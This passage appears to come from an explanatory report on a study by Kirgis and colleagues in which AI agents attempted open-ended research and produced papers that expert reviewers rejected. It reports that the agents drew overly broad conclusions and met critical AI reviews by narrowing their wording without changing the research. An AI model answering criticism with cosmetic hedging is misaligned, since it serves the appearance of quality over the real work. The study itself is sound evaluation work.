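Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written them to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. Only the first is close to alignment research, but neither had a score that the agents could simply maximise.

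The agents again used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. They did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to those the human authors had started with.

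Both papers were clear rejections. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6, and the other scored 1. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the results were poor, and then drawn conclusions that were much too broad. In the second paper, they concluded from a few failed methods that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

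Both agents had resources left and used less than half of their budgets for model use. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and made no fundamental changes after that.

A copy of the model had also reviewed the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the points that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but they didn't change the research. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that models may judge research better than they produce it, as Leike's argument implies. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have made the same recommendations. To measure the reviewer's accuracy, someone would need to give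 it good papers too.

Other automated reviews were more favourable. One tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports scores from a reviewer called SAR, apparently the same tool, for 39 papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Their average was 5.45, between the averages for rejected human papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). The score is weak evidence that the AI papers were good, because it differs so little between accepted and rejected human papers.

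Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model found a better set of real data but again made no new contribution, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers also disclose their public scepticism that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and companies have since released better models.

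Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. The lack of a score probably mattered, but the tasks also differed in other ways. An agent could succeed in Chen's study by adapting a known method, while Kirgis's reviewers expected an original contribution. Kirgis's agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing.

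The reviewers in Kirgis's study could judge the papers confidently partly because they had spent months on the same questions and had their own answers. No reviewer has such an answer to compare with a model's proposal for aligning systems more capable than people.
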